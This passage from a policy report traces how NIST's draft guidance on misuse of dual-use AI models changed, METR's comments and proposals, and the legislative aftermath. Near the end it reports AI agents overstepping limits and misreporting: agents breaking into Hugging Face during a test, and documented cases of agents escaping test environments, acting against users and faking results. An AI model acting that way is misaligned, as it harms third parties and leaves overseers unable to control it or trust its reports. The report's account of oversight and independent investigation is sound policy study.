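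Much of the disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is poor. Stanford proposed that AISI not discourage open release until someone had evidence of added risk, whereas under the first draft's red-team condition, a developer needed evidence before it could call misuse unlikely. AISI did not fully adopt either position in the second draft. It dropped the condition and removed a line in Appendix B that asked developers to consider when publishing weights is appropriate, but it added a suggestion that developers consider offering a model through an API first, to understand its effects before making it downloadable.

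The marginal-risk wording neither advances nor hinders METR's aim. It affects how much risk a developer has to manage, but doesn't help anyone find out whether a safeguard works.

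## Holding developers to account

AISI had no power to penalize a developer that ignored its guidance, but voluntary guidance can still constrain a company. If a company announces what it will do, customers, employees and journalists can object when it does something else, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives consumers about its practices. Disclosure lets outsiders compare promises with conduct, and they can rely on it more if an independent evaluator has checked it. Lawmakers and regulators can also refer to the guidance in binding rules. Even without such a rule, a court deciding whether a company was negligent may treat published guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

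METR's one-line summary of its September 2024 filing does not mention accountability. But AISI changed its advice on the subject considerably between the two drafts, and METR addressed its legal side a month after the filing.

### Limits set in advance

A risk threshold is a level of risk that a developer says in advance it will not accept. In Practice 2.1 of the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to define one for each threat profile, taking into account how much the model might lower the cost of the malicious task, increase the number of people who could carry it out and improve the attackers' results. The draft suggested documenting the thresholds themselves, which would let anyone who received the documentation compare the company's later risk assessments with them.

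Each company set these thresholds itself, and AISI advised companies to keep refining them, for example when they came to expect greater benefits from the model. A company could raise a threshold just as its model was about to cross it, but people who had seen the old threshold would at least notice the change and could ask for a reason.

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute rewrote Practice 2.1 so that developers match each worrying capability they expect with measures to manage it. For example, a developer might decide to limit access to vetted security professionals if its model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software. The institute suggested that developers document their criteria for choosing the measures and explain why the measures are adequate. The draft still mentioned an organization's "risk tolerances" as something to consider, but it no longer suggested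 a threshold for each threat profile.

There are good reasons for the change. A company can test whether its model exploits software flaws, but the risk also depends on how many criminals want to use the model, what else they need and how well their targets defend themselves. Nobody can estimate these factors precisely. Matching capabilities to precautions is also closer to how companies' own safety frameworks work. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a comment of 15 March on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, noted that most major US developers saw value in measurable capability thresholds, above which a model may pose severe risks.

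However, AISI did not ask for anything measurable in Practice 2.1. A developer that promises to restrict any model with "advanced hacking skills" can decide after the tests what counts as advanced. Outsiders with the test results could tell whether a developer had kept a promise to restrict any model that solves half of a particular set of hacking tasks. AISI could have asked for capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds.

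AISI also applied risk thresholds to model theft, in Practice 3.2 of the first draft. Before developing a more capable model, a developer was supposed to combine its estimate of the model's capabilities with the probability that someone would steal it. It would then "adjust or halt further development" until the risk was within its thresholds. For example, if a developer estimates a 2% chance of theft and a 10% chance that a thief would then use the model in a serious attack, the combined risk is 0.2%. If its threshold is 0.1%, the developer would have to improve its security until the chance of theft is no more than 1%, change its plans for the model, or wait.

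In the second draft, AISI dropped this as a separate practice and moved the advice on halting into a recommendation about security. The draft still advises developers to sufficiently reduce the risk of unauthorized access before building a model that depends on secrecy, and to adjust or halt development if they learn that this risk has increased. This advice is among the most demanding in the document. But the developer in the example no longer has to meet a figure of 0.1%, and can decide at the time whether 0.2% is acceptable.

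METR took a similar position on halting in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay it published two days after the second draft. METR argued that companies should try to forecast what future models will be able to do and avoid developing any that their precautions can't safely handle.

### Who sees the evidence

AISI weakened accountability most clearly in Practice 7.2. In the first draft, it advised developers to regularly share information about their risk management through a process that provided "meaningful accountability". Developers were supposed to choose recipients who were independent of the model's development and deployment and "empowered to provide accountability", for example by publicly disclosing deficiencies in how the company managed risk.

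In the second draft, the recipients were other developers, companies that build on the model and others in the supply chain. The stated purpose was "to advance the science of AI safety". AISI asked for the same level of detail as before and added advice to share threat profiles with the public. This may spread good methods faster, since a small developer can start from a larger one's threat profiles. But a competitor or business customer has little reason to police the developer, and AISI no longer asked that any recipient be free to publish what it finds.

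AISI similarly revised Practice 6.3, on reporting problems, to suggest that developers record possible deficiencies in their risk management and any errors they find in their own disclosures. This record would be valuable, but AISI marked it "for internal use". An independent recipient under the first draft's Practice 7.2 could have made the same deficiencies public.

AISI kept accountability among the aims of Objective 7 and added a passage on outside evaluators and auditors. In that passage, it wrote that a community of evaluators and auditors "helps maintain accountability for model developers", and suggested that they help set standards, formalize audits and review developers' documentation, but it didn't advise developers to give them access. Elsewhere in both drafts, AISI advised developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and to consider giving vetted researchers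 access to models with fewer safeguards.

The advice on public transparency reports in Practice 7.1 became stronger. AISI had previously asked for the results of tests before deployment, and now also asked for post-deployment results and plans for improving safety and security. It also suggested aligning the reports with public commitments that companies had already made to the White House, under the G7's code of conduct and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which would let readers check a company's report against its commitments.

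Companies may not keep the commitments they sign. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of companies' safety frameworks, lists six organizations, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework when METR compiled the list. METR could identify the missing frameworks because the commitments were public and specific.

### Objections from industry

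In its comment on the first draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called itself a longtime "staunch advocate" of NIST's work on AI governance, so at least one major business lobby was not hostile to NIST guidance in principle. SIIA made more specific complaints, including that AISI assumed dual-use models were uniform. If models differ widely in design, users and release methods, a disclosure that suits one may make little sense for another.

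SIIA's request for "aspirational" labels raises the separate problem that a company can't sensibly promise to stay below a level of risk that nobody can measure. AISI had already called its objectives "aspirational" in the first draft, but not the practices under them.

Another worry is that a court might later treat the practices as the standard of care. If a company adopted them and fell short, that failure could then be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less and write less down, so softer wording might persuade more companies to take part.

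By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center urged NIST in EPIC (2024) to work with other agencies toward consistent, enforceable standards instead of purely voluntary ones.

The complaint about uniformity barely applies to risk thresholds, because AISI let each developer set its own for each threat profile. Immature measurement is a good reason not to publish a precise number, but it makes outside scrutiny more useful, since a result that depends heavily on the evaluators' judgment benefits more from review by someone without a stake in the product. AISI could have made the thresholds provisional and kept the independent recipients. The worry about liability is harder to answer, because AISI is part of a standards agency and could not protect companies that follow guidance in good faith, as a legislature could.

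### An attempt to give the guidance legal force

In a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security on 11 October 2024, METR tried to get NIST AI 800-1 written into the bureau's proposed rule on mandatory reporting. METR supported the proposal, which also covered the largest computing clusters, and noted that it would affect few, if any, organizations at the time.

The proposed rule required a company to report its model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing". METR wanted to add "based on relevant guidance from NIST AI 800-1" after that phrase, followed by a list of tests whose results a company would have to report if it had run them. The list covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves.

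METR based its legal argument on Executive Order 14110, which had told the Commerce Department to require reports on red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under the section that led to NIST AI 800-1. The order also listed the tests. The bureau repeated that list in the notes explaining its proposed rule but left it out of the rule itself.

METR also proposed changing "performance" to "safety" where NIST's draft asked companies to describe what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures whether a model can help build a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model.

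The letter included a table of measures the bureau could request. For hacking, METR suggested results on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges. For the risk that AI speeds up its own development, it proposed asking a company's employees how much faster they expected AI capabilities to progress in the next year. For security, it proposed a checklist drawn from a report by the research institute RAND that sets out five levels of protection for model weights. Companies could have completed the survey and the checklist with little effort, because neither requires testing the model.

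METR's wording would have made AISI's voluntary guidance a reference point for reports that companies had to file by law. Officials could have asked a company why its tests fell short of what NIST advised. But METR's list covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run none of them would have had little to report. The rule also would not have set a required level of safety or blocked any release.

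The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and none appears to have followed. The revocation also removed the instruction that METR's argument relied on. In its March 2025 comment, METR suggested building a reporting system on a different Commerce Department rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. In May, the department announced that it would rescind that rule.

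### What became of the guidance

Trump revoked the order five days after NIST published the second draft. On 23 January, he directed agencies to review what they had done under it. NIST was still inviting comments on the draft when it updated its web page on 4 February.

Several groups responded. The Center for AI Policy commended NIST and welcomed the expanded guidance for companies across the supply chain. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also filed comments (CDT, 2025). AISI could draw on these responses for a third version.

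The Commerce Department renamed AISI in June and narrowed its focus to national security risks and working with industry. The renamed center has since drafted separate guidance on measurement, NIST AI 800-2. Searches found no final version of NIST AI 800-1 as of December 2026. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, describes the draft as still active as of August 2025. The guidance has apparently remained a draft for nearly two years.

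NIST AI 800-1 is still a draft, which matters because lawmakers have since used the technique METR proposed. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national standards and define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A final version of the NIST guidance would have been an obvious standard to cite, but companies can more easily ignore a draft. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's sample safety framework for a hypothetical developer, published in August 2025, drew primarily on the European code (METR, 2025).

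### METR's proposals since 2025

In its March 2025 comment, METR asked the government to go well beyond voluntary guidance and have NIST lead the creation of "narrowly-tailored formal standards" for how and when developers measure critical capabilities. METR included capabilities that threaten the public directly, such as helping to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and those that could amplify other risks, such as working for long periods without human help, automating AI research and undermining human control.

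METR argued that developers alone can't ensure that everyone creates and follows such standards. It quoted Google DeepMind's warning, in a safety policy, that its precautions would protect society only if all relevant organizations took similar ones. Competition makes this a serious problem for voluntary guidance, since a company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

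METR also wanted the government to prepare stronger measures in case they became necessary:

- reports to the government on training runs above a certain scale
- public disclosure of at least some results from tests of critical capabilities
- reviews by AISI of companies' risk management plans and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe
- security requirements that increase with a model's capabilities

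If tests suggested serious risk was imminent, METR thought the government might also need to review some models before companies developed them. It limited most of these ideas to the largest or most capable models, which partly addresses SIIA's concern about treating all models alike.

In June 2025, METR published a post, which it labeled preliminary, on what companies should share about the risks of their most advanced models. According to the summary *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged that disclosure might discourage developers from looking for risks or leak competitive information. To address this, it proposed that companies could share some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This is closer to Practice 7.2 in AISI's first draft than to the version in its second, because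 some of the recipients would be independent of the AI industry.

METR updated its survey of company safety policies that December. The first version, from August 2024, covered three policies, and in all three the companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. This was a weak promise, because a company can explore oversight indefinitely without accepting any. By 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve policies. More companies had adopted safety policies even though the law in most places didn't require them, but each company still wrote its own terms.

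Some outside scrutiny also happens voluntarily. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, published between October 2025 and November 2026. In this arrangement, a developer gives an outside group information and the group publishes its assessment, much as AISI recommended in the first draft. But Anthropic could withdraw, and other companies don't have to take part.

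That weakness became more obvious in July 2026 when, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents acted on their own, so the incident falls outside guidance on deliberate misuse, but it raised the same question of who can investigate a developer. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", and called for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony.

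METR wanted companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It asked that investigators be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be a natural candidate for this work, but a company investigating itself has a more direct conflict of interest.

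METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September. Senator Josh Hawley had also sent OpenAI 16 questions about it, with answers due by 1 October. Even so, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* called the chance of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election remote.
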